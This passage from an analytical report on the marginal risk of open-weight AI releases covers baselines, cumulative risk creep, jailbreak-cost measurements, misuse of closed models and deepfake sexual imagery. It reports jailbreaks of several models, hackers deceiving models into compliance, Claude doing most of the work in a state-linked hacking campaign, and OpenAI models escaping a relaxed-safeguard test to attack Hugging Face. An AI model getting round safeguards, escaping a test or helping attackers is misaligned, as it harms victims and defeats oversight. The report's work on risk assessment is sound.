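Each term is the total expected harm from all groups of actors, and the second term is the baseline. Only one of the two situations will happen, so the harm in the other can only be estimated.

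Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than total risk. Catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them, but *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers can often usefully compare two risks without knowing the probability of either. They should express the difference as an amount of harm rather than a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

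### Six steps and seven studies

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known method for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. The group of 25 includes academics as well as employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open models. The group adapted the method from computer security and used it to check seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse.

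| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Studies that left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | 0 of 7 |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models | 2 of 7 |
| Existing defences | How well filters, laws and police already limit it | 3 of 7 |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to closed models, search engines and older tools | 4 of 7 |
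| Ease of new defences | How far defences could adapt, including by using AI | 1 of 7 |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | 4 of 7 |

Several other studies covered a step partially, and only the one on child sexual abuse material completed all six. The study of biological weapons described a clear threat, in which untrained people obtain a virus that could cause a pandemic, but did not compare open models with information already on the internet. The study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of spreading it through fake accounts that escape moderation, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably much larger.

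They stress that an incomplete analysis can still be right, but on its own it doesn't show whether open models add risk. A developer therefore can't treat missing evidence as a low estimate of that risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders can use AI too, and the operator of a closed model cannot easily tell an attacker from a programmer checking their own code. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can use a fine-tuned image model once somebody has shared it, and the defences are weak. A developer therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of harm.

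### Which gaps have closed since

The seven studies were already strongest in describing the threat, and the later descriptions by Zhang and by Tse and colleagues are more exact.

Estimates of existing risk have improved for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models several kinds of attack, such as ransomware against small businesses, first as if attackers got no significant benefit from AI and then as if they all used it fully. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how to build the first estimate from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. But the difference between the two estimates measures the contribution of AI as a whole, not that of one open-weight release.

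Evidence about particular releases still mostly concerns what models can do. Wallace and colleagues explain that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it gave more weight than before to comparisons with existing models because it could do so little after publishing the weights. Such comparisons do not show how many more people would try to cause harm and succeed.

Defences have changed less. Casper and colleagues report little research on safety tools designed for open-weight models. The 2024 analysis's low estimate for software flaws also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by the American AI company Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Defenders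 can use such models too, so the marginal risk could still be low, but the 2024 analysis is no longer enough to show it.

Most developers publish little that would help estimate marginal risk. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation standards they propose, and most met none.

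### One release, four baselines

Even with perfect evidence, the result depends on the baseline. In this version of the invented example, the population is the same but its figures are yearly totals. An uncensored copy of an older open-weight model is already in circulation, costs $10 to use and gives a 36% chance of success. A developer plans to publish a better model and expects somebody to share an uncensored copy at once, which would also cost $10 to use but give a 40% chance of success. After the release, the expected total is 4,202.5 successes a year. The developer will go ahead if the release adds no more than 500 successes a year.

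| Baseline | Successes in the year without the release | Added by the release | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.5 | 4,200 | No |
| Closed models with their actual safeguards | 152.5 | 4,050 | No |
| Open models already released | 3,782.5 | 420 | Yes |
| A closed model that a rival's open one will match in three months | 4,097.5 | 105 | Yes |

With a no-AI baseline, the developer measures how much worse things are than they would be if nobody had AI models. This baseline stays fixed as models improve, but a developer who uses it also attributes to the new release harm that people are already doing with other models.

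With closed models as the baseline, the developer measures what open weights add if people could otherwise use only a company's service. The estimate has to reflect how well the safeguards work in practice, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. With the stronger safeguards from the earlier example, which made the motivated actors give up on the closed model, the release would add 4,200 successes instead of 4,050. If the safeguards stopped nobody and the closed model were as cheap and useful as the new one, the release would add nothing. OpenAI came close to assuming this in its biology tests of gpt-oss, which used a closed model without refusals for comparison.

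Thinking Machines used existing open models as its baseline when it released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions that would comply with harmful requests. These versions did about as well on biological, chemical and hacking tasks as existing open-weight models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, though it called such a finding "important but not sufficient".

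The last baseline includes what will probably happen next. Suppose a closed model already has the new model's abilities and another developer will publish an equally capable open-weight model in three months. The release then only brings the extra harm forward by three months, so it adds 105 successes over the year, a quarter of 420.

Only the last two rows describe what would happen if the developer withheld the model, so only they estimate marginal risk as the formula defines it. Which of them is right depends on whether the rival will actually release its model. A developer can legitimately use either row, but neither shows whether 3,782.5 successes a year was acceptable to begin with.

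The four baselines can also agree. If the new model helps the determined actors too, by as much as in the earlier example of rare but severe attacks, that help adds the equivalent of 50,000 ordinary successes a year, or 12,500 if a rival catches up after three months. The release is then far over the limit on every baseline.

### How risk can grow while every release passes

Suppose that ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises the existing risk by 10%, and that the limit for a single release is 15%. All ten releases are assessed correctly and pass, yet together they raise risk to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰).

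The most serious problem with judging each release against the last is that small increases in risk can add up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this approach could easily make total risk grow exponentially, and calls it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" for open-weight models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) and Williams and colleagues both compare the problem to a frog not noticing the water heating up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also recognises that small increases can accumulate.

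A related difficulty is that a developer's marginal risk can look small when other developers are dangerous too. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* compares marginal-risk reasoning to that of a virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which takes comfort in others being careless too. In the comments, its author imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%. If one stopped, the chance would fall only to 96%, so each developer could claim a marginal risk of about three percentage points.

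Other industries compare risks in ways that make this drift harder. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. That standard can only stay the same or improve, whereas an AI developer that allows itself 15% more risk than the last release can lower its standard with every release.

The figure of 2.6 depends on every release adding 10%. A model no better than those already available may add nothing, and the total can fall if defences improve faster than models. The objection is strongest when each model is somewhat more capable than the last, which is how AI has developed so far.

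### Ways to stop the drift

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, for example at the technology of 2023. With a limit of 15% above that level, the first of the ten releases passes and the second fails, because together they add 21%. But once other companies have pushed risk past the limit, even a release that adds none will fail. A fixed baseline is therefore good for detecting that total risk is too high, but bad for deciding which release to stop. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) found that developers were inconsistent about whether their baseline included existing AI models, and want them to make this clear.

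Another remedy is to limit the cumulative increase in risk. If the limit were 50%, the first four of the ten releases would pass, raising risk by 46% in total, and the fifth would exceed the limit. But somebody would have to track the total across companies and countries and decide who could use the remaining allowance. If it went to whoever published first, developers would have a reason to hurry. Tse and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which developers periodically review whether the overall trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. With open-weight models, most of that reduction would have to come from better defences, because nobody can recall the earlier releases.

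Another approach is to judge the release policy instead of the single release. Each developer adds 10% to the risk, but a policy that lets all ten go ahead adds about 160%, much as unrestricted fishing can empty the sea even though each boat makes little difference. A company can fairly reply that it controls only its own releases, so this approach is more useful to regulators and standard-setters. Özcan and colleagues propose rules of this kind, in which a model's openness depends on how safe its developer has shown it to be.

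A developer could combine these remedies, using existing models to estimate how much risk its release adds and a fixed baseline to decide how much more risk is tolerable. If the total risk were already high, the developer would need to show that its release added close to none.

### If someone else will release it anyway

The last row of the table relies on the argument that someone else will publish an equal model anyway. This argument is sound if that model is already available and people who want to do harm can use it just as easily.

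Those conditions can fail even when two models get the same test scores. Williams and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a company weakens its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. They point out that criminals may not know which model would help them most and may use the best-known one. Switching can also take effort, particularly from a hosted model to one that people have to run themselves. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone. For similar reasons, Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

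If the rival's model does not exist yet, its release is a prediction. In the example, the new model adds 420 successes a year, or 35 a month, until a rival catches up. If that is certain to happen after three months, the total is 105. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that it happens after three months and a 20% chance that it doesn't happen within two years. The expected number over two years is then

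35 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 24) = 252

The 20% chance that no rival appears contributes twice as much to this total as the 80% chance that one does. A developer that is fairly confident a rival would replace it may still be responsible for most of the harm it hoped to discount.

Delay can also help more than its length alone suggests. Suppose that half of the 420 extra successes would come in the first three months, before defenders had adapted. If defenders could spend those months preparing for the rival's model, releasing now would add 210 successes instead of 105. Anthropic tried to give defenders this kind of head start by first offering Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations. Thinking Machines compares this to privately telling a software company about a flaw so that it can prepare a fix before the public learns of it. The benefit depends on defenders having access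 to a capable model during the delay and using the time to prepare.

A release also affects what other developers do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Predicting that someone else will publish then makes it more likely that someone will. Holding back could have the opposite effect, but only if other developers notice and follow, which a small company has little reason to expect.

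Even when the argument is factually correct, it may not settle who is responsible. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who has jobs at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. Some courts would still hold all five liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together.

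The argument is most convincing for a model much less capable than others that people can already download. It is weakest for a model that is the most capable open-weight model when it is released, because people can't yet download an equally capable one.

### When a release prevents harm

A release can also reduce harm, for example by helping security teams repair software before attackers find its flaws. Marginal risk should include this:

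M = (harm the release adds) − (harm the release prevents)

If the model in the example adds 420 successful attacks a year but helps defenders stop 600 that would otherwise have succeeded, M is −180, and keeping the model private would be more dangerous than releasing it. Tse and colleagues point out that people can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own systems, which can speed up their response to an attack. They add that total risk falls only if defences spread faster than attackers gain new abilities.

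Harm and defensive benefit must be measured against the same baseline. If defenders could have stopped 550 of the 600 attacks with an older open model, the release prevents only 50 more, and M is 370. A developer who argues that attackers gain little because equally capable models already exist must discount the defensive value of its own model for the same reason.

Releasing a model may also reduce a different harm from the one it increases. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that open-weight models at the level it discusses reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because outside researchers can study them freely and the public learns more about what AI can do. The essay concedes that the same researchers might also speed up AI progress, and that the balance depends on quantities that are hard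 to estimate. A developer weighing such a benefit against an increase in fraud or cyberattacks has to compare very different harms, and the result will depend heavily on how it does so.

Privacy, lower prices and competition are good reasons to release a model, but they do not reduce M, because they do not prevent the harm it measures. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method does not weigh such benefits against the risk, and so is not a complete way to decide whether to release a model.

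### Marginal risk in government policy

In July 2024 the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, used marginal risk to decide whether the government should restrict open-weight models. It compared their risks and benefits with those of closed models and other existing technology. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, but that it could not rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, assess it and be ready to act.

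That advice made sense only with continued government monitoring. By August 2026 the Trump administration had a voluntary safety review for AI models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the review apparently excluded open-weight models, though it notes that little is known about the programme. If this is right, the review does not cover the models whose release is hardest to reverse.

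Williams and colleagues write that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies take existing open models into account when they decide on security measures. It is less clear whether companies can do the same for safety measures.

### Marginal risk in developers' policies

Williams and colleagues examined the safety policies that thirteen AI developers had published by October 2025. At least six referred, directly or indirectly, to risk relative to competitors' models, but they used different baselines.

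Amazon considered what a model adds to "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which is close to a baseline without AI unless "tools" includes other models. Microsoft's baseline explicitly included open-weight models that were already available. Meta said that a model reached its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this builds the replacement argument into the threshold. If two equally dangerous models are available, the catastrophe could occur with either one, so neither meets the threshold.

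Other companies treated competitors' behaviour as a possible reason to relax their own safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. Under a broader version in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protections. It would then also press the US government to act on the overall risk. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, but the company had to confirm the competitor's behaviour rigorously, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

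Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 allowed weaker security for a model if it was no more capable than public models with weaker security, or if the benefits of publishing its weights outweighed the risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the company down for letting comparisons with competitors justify its decisions. Every company it reviewed scored below 25% for defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept.

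The clauses are reasonable if a company can tell what its competitor has done. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned that marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". They add that companies often lack the information to judge a competitor's safeguards and have a commercial reason to underestimate them. The problem is smaller when the competitor's model is open-weight, because the company can download it, test it and try to remove its refusals. If the model is closed, an outsider can try to misuse it but sees little of the monitoring and account checks behind the service.

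## How much misuse closed models prevent

Safeguards on closed models stop many casual abusers and make misuse harder for persistent ones, but some models are better protected than others. In July 2026, testers found reliable ways past the safeguards of two leading closed models for less than $300 each, but nothing they tried worked on two others. An open release can add more harm when closed models' safeguards stop more abusers.

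### What each safeguard adds to an abuser's costs

Under the rule for who acts, a provider can lower an abuser's chance of success, p, or raise the abuser's cost, c, which includes the risk of getting caught.

| Safeguard | What it adds for an abuser | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Time spent disguising requests, and a lower chance of a useful answer | A plausible excuse often works |
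| Filters on requests and answers | A second barrier, separate from the model | Attackers and defenders often send the same material |
| Account monitoring | A risk that the provider notices a pattern and works out who is behind it | Each provider sees only its own service |
| Bans | Interrupted work and the price of a new account | New accounts are cheap |
| Identity checks | The need for a false or stolen identity | A stolen account belongs to a real customer |
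| Limited release | The need to deceive or break into an approved organisation | It helps only until a similar model is on general sale or free to download |

Refusals and filters mostly judge one request or conversation at a time, but many harmful projects consist of requests that look ordinary. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a studio in China that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles. In two weeks, at least 25,000 people talked to these profiles, believing they were paying to meet humans. The studio's instructions read like those of a normal companion app, and Claude complied in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. No single exchange revealed the deception, so catching a scheme like this requires monitoring across accounts.

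Monitoring can also expose the people misusing a model. Anthropic traced one hacking group, which had targeted about fifty organisations, to the Chinese city of Changsha and identified two of its members as undergraduates. The group would not have risked being exposed this way if it had run a model on its own machines.

### Two models that broke and two that held

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measured how much it costs to get past the safeguards of four leading closed models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", reusable ways of defeating a model's safeguards, by trying 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations guided by experts. To count, a jailbreak had to work on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive,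 and cyber.

| Model | Found at random (of 1,000) | Found with expert guidance (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The zeros do not prove that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure. The testers left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more powerful, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the results as a floor on how vulnerable the models are. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies reported that every system tested had eventually failed, although the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The improvement came from developers' engineering work on their safeguards, and more capable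 models were not much harder to break.

Motivated actors in the invented example value success at $2,000, so an extra cost of $14,000 would deter all of them, but it would matter little to someone who values success at $1 million. One person can also find a jailbreak and share it, just as a volunteer shares an uncensored copy. But providers can patch a jailbreak once it circulates widely, so Timm and colleagues expected copied jailbreaks to work less well and built their own variations.

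Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists whom one model refuses could "shop around" for another. The closed-model baseline for an open release is therefore the most easily broken closed model that is good enough for the job, which in July 2026 could be one that cost $58 to break. Compared with that baseline, an open-weight model no more capable than Grok 4.5 adds fairly little harm. But FAR.AI found that every weakness was of a type that other companies already defend against. If the developers of Grok and Gemini adopted those defenses, the same open-weight model would add more harm.

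### What abusers have done with closed models

The best-known case is an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), another Anthropic study, adds that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. People set the strategy and directed the final theft of data, while Claude explored the networks and decided what to try next.

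Claude's safeguards failed to stop it from helping the group. Monitoring did catch the group, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. With a private copy of an equally capable model, the group could have continued until its victims noticed.

Guru and colleagues also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The ratings also are not a direct measure of harm, because they combine the abuser's intent and skill, Claude's contribution, and the actual or potential damage.

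Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of misuse, including fraud, propaganda, surveillance and weapons development. In one case, a single French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and breached at least 14 of them.

Evidence from outside the AI companies also shows the safeguards failing. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, a study by the security company Cisco Talos, Biasini (2026) examined logs that AI programs had left on hackers' own computers. Across platforms, most of the hackers got the models to comply by giving a simple false assurance. One model objected to helping the operator of an attack service, but only after it had built the tools.

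### Bans and the market in access

An abuser whose account is banned can often get another with little effort or money. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who automate sign-ups, exploit free trials and pool many accounts behind one connection, so that losing one account hardly interrupts their work. Criminals also sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to Long Yue's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese account of a Financial Times interview with Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account.

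Much of this access is stolen. Companies that build products on Claude connect to it with secret keys, and thieves search public code and apps for exposed keys. The key's owner pays for the abuser's use, and the abuse appears under the owner's name. This largely defeats identity checks, because the owner is a genuine customer. Anthropic found that the French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, and members of an extortion gang used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

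The black market has drawbacks for its customers too. Anthropic found one group that sold cheap "Claude" access but secretly passed requests to a different model and stole the buyers' passwords. Google reported in February 2026 that underground services sold as independent criminal models relied on jailbroken commercial ones. A buyer who pays for a private tool may therefore still depend on a company that can detect the misuse and cut it off.

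Providers can make resale harder. Anthropic asks some users to prove their identity when it detects signs of resale or access from countries it does not serve, and bans those who fail. It also tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together, which disrupts an abuser more than losing accounts one at a time.

### What the safeguards have stopped

Anthropic's strictest filters seem to have prevented some misuse. Anthropic found no malicious use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case in which a rival company was copying a model's abilities. This may be partly because these models are newer and Mythos was never open to the general public. The filters' effect is clearer in the case of a researcher who spent weeks planning experiments to adapt a dangerous virus to mammals. The researcher did all the work with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku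 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on better ones blocked it. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help.

However, the filters cover only part of biology. In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins with little interference because Anthropic had built the filters to keep novices from making known biological weapons. The same work could lead to a painkiller or a poison, and a filter cannot detect which one the researcher intends to make. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

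Limited release has also withstood at least one determined attacker. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Every attempt to reach the model failed, although the group stole ordinary keys. How long this protection stays useful depends on other developers. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users.

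Early detection matters most when an operation takes time to build. Anthropic banned an account that a French advertising agency had used to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. The sites had attracted few real readers by then and might never have attracted many, since most of the propaganda operations Anthropic described drew little genuine attention. It is therefore hard to say how much influence the ban prevented.

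### Where blocked abusers go

When a closed model refuses a request, the user can try again with another account, switch to a less protected closed model, use an open-weight model, or give up. Threat-intelligence reports contain examples of the first three, but no good estimate of how common each is.

Banned users can return to the same provider quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it. The operator was back within days. The developers also set up the platform to use more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, but someone who did could use the same arrangement.

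Anthropic says that Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material, and tried to collect examples of Fable's hacking skills. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has a stake in this account. If the account is right, weak safeguards on closed models can also make open-weight models more capable of harm.

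There are also signs that criminals are moving to open-weight models. Biasini describes a hacker who abandoned a model that refused and finished the job with an uncensored one. ReliaQuest, a security company, reports in *AI is making existing cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (2026), a summary of its own research, that criminals routinely complain about the safeguards on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. One forum post called GPT models "unusable for a long time now", according to SecurityBrief UK. ReliaQuest also found that criminals' preferences were shifting towards open-weight models such as Qwen and Mistral, even though these may be less capable. Flashpoint, another security company, counted more than 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI in the first half of 2026 and concluded in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* that criminals now had easy access to open-source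 AI. But posts take little effort to write, and people who complain about a model may still be using it.

Some would-be abusers of AI had probably been giving up or never trying. Researchers told Axios that restricted access, high costs and a lack of incentive to change had kept many criminals from adopting AI, but that these barriers were falling, partly because of open-weight models (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). A security analyst quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* pointed out that hackers who can run GLM-5.2 themselves no longer need to buy stolen keys or jailbreaks. Another cautioned that most criminals still lack the skill to use AI on the scale they would like.

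Marginal risk depends on how many blocked abusers switch to an open-weight model and how well it works for them. Suppose closed models block 1,000 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If 30% of the attackers switch to an open-weight model that is 80% as effective for them, 240 of the attacks still succeed (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.8), and the safeguards prevent 760 instead of 1,000. If the attackers had no other way to succeed, the open-weight model adds the harm from those 240 attacks. Nobody has measured either percentage, and both are likely to rise as open-weight models improve.

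### Why the record favours open models

Nearly all the detailed cases of misuse involve closed models, especially Claude, partly because Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude and publishes what it finds, while nobody can monitor a private copy of GLM-5.2. Even CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, an October 2026 article, opens with Anthropic's disclosure that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

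The size of the distortion depends on how much likelier a closed case is to come to light:

true ratio of closed to open cases = reported ratio × (chance that an open case is reported ÷ chance that a closed case is reported)

Suppose 90 of 100 reported misuse cases involve closed models, a ratio of nine to one. If misuse of a closed model is ten times as likely to be reported as misuse of an open one, the true ratio is 0.9 to one, and closed models account for about 47% of misuse. These figures are hypothetical because nobody knows how many private cases go unseen.

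The security company CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups that had left their AI systems exposed on the internet between May and August 2026. The groups had mostly used Claude, along with open-weight DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. Because this evidence comes from the attackers' side, it suggests that closed models' large share is not purely a result of providers reporting on themselves. But four groups are a tiny sample, and hackers careful enough to run everything privately are also less likely to leave a server open. Biasini's logs are also biased towards closed models, because they came from programs that mostly connect to those models.

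Even the model name in a log can be wrong. Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, with Moonshot forwarding almost 300,000 in ten days. Some customers who thought they were using these developers' open-weight models were therefore using a closed one.

Reports of attacks also leave out people who lost interest after a model refused their request. So the published cases probably understate both the misuse of open-weight models and the misuse that closed models deter, and they cannot show which is understated more.

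### When safeguards block the defenders

Safeguards against attackers can also block the people investigating them. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, safeguards prevented its staff from using commercial models to study the attack. Those models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, finishing in hours what would usually have taken days.

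Biasini explains that the intruders at the company were OpenAI's own closed models, which had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed their safeguards. The attack did not involve an uncensored open-weight model, and the filters on other closed models delayed the response to it.

The features that helped Hugging Face would also help an attacker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI doubts that defenders benefit as much as attackers from such openness, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

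Hugging Face said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to check it before an emergency. Providers of hosted models could instead exempt defenders from these safety measures after verifying their identity. Anthropic already had such a programme in June 2026, the month before the break-in, but defenders must join beforehand for it to help in an emergency. If most of them did, they would need open-weight models less, and a release like GLM-5.2 would deserve less credit for the attacks it helps to stop. Defenders would still have to send their logs to an outside company, and Hugging Face's logs contained stolen credentials.

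## Sexual images of real people and children: common intent, little skill

Many people would make a sexual image of someone they know if it took a minute, but until recently few could have faked one convincingly. Open-weight image models have removed most of the need for skill. The next step is easy too, because sharing the image with a whole school takes seconds. In the rule for who acts, g is small for a large group of people, and c has fallen almost to zero.

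Fake sexual images harm the real people they depict. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes child abuse material online, quotes a girl whose classmates made fake nudes of her when she was 14. She said they caused the same shame as a real photograph would have.

### How a model learns one person's face

A typical image model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits a written description. It has learned from a vast number of captioned images what people look like in general, but not what a particular private individual looks like. Someone can teach it by fine-tuning it on photographs of that individual. This usually produces a small set of extra weights that can be saved as a separate file, called an adaptation. Anyone with this file and the original model can make new pictures of the same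 individual.

The maker of an adaptation collects the photographs and does the training, so everyone who uses it afterwards only has to describe a scene. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) studied a site where users offered rewards for custom work and found that most requests were for reusable adaptations rather than finished images.

Nudification tools are even easier to use. They turn one photograph of a clothed person into a nude version, so the user doesn't have to train a model on that person first. Many are commercial apps that charge for each image.

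### Almost 35,000 likenesses

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, measured the supply of models adapted to depict real people. The researchers collected the records of every model labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, but generated no images. Between November 2022 and the end of 2024, users uploaded 34,439 of these models and downloaded them 14.9 million times. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when a better open-weight image model came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

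The researchers also labelled 15,349 models by hand, from the two most popular open-weight families on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. The term "celebrity" was applied loosely, and one woman depicted by a model on Civitai had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

According to their descriptions, many of the models were trained on as few as 20 photographs. Most people with a social media account have posted that many of themselves. One tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a good home computer.

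As with uncensored language models, a few people posted much of the total. Of the 2,804 uploaders, one posted 975 models and about half posted only one. On average, each uploader's models had about 5,300 downloads.

These figures count models that reproduce real people's likenesses, not just those made for sexual images. Only 14.5% of the models had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 0.4% had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. The rule applied to the sample pictures on a model's page, so an uploader could comply by showing only non-sexual pictures, even if the model was made for pornography.

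### From celebrities to classmates

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) covers 41 days of posts in early 2026 from a section of an anonymous forum where people request fake sexual images and others make them for free. Of the 24,105 images and videos identified, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The difference is partly due to the choice of site, since a major site in the earlier research allowed only celebrities. The classifier used to identify celebrities was also only 88% accurate in a check of 100 images. Even so, requests for images of ordinary people outnumbered requests for celebrities by almost three to one.

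According to an automatic detector, one family of open-weight models produced over 42% of the images and another produced about two-thirds of the videos. Older face-swapping programs had required considerable expertise, so few people could use them. The forum still depended on a few active producers, but anyone could ask them for a picture.

The best evidence of how common the intent is comes from *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), which reports an experiment by the European research group AI Forensics. The group put ordinary-looking image editors on Hugging Face, recorded visitors' requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week it received 1,081 different requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests (about 650) were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in an uploaded picture. Some of the people pictured may have been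 AI-generated. Recognisable public figures accounted for only 3.6% of requests. About 50 requests targeted a child.

People who try a free image editor on a site for AI developers are not typical of the public, so the 73% can't be applied to everyone. But the researchers had not advertised their editors for sexual use, and the visitors needed no skill.

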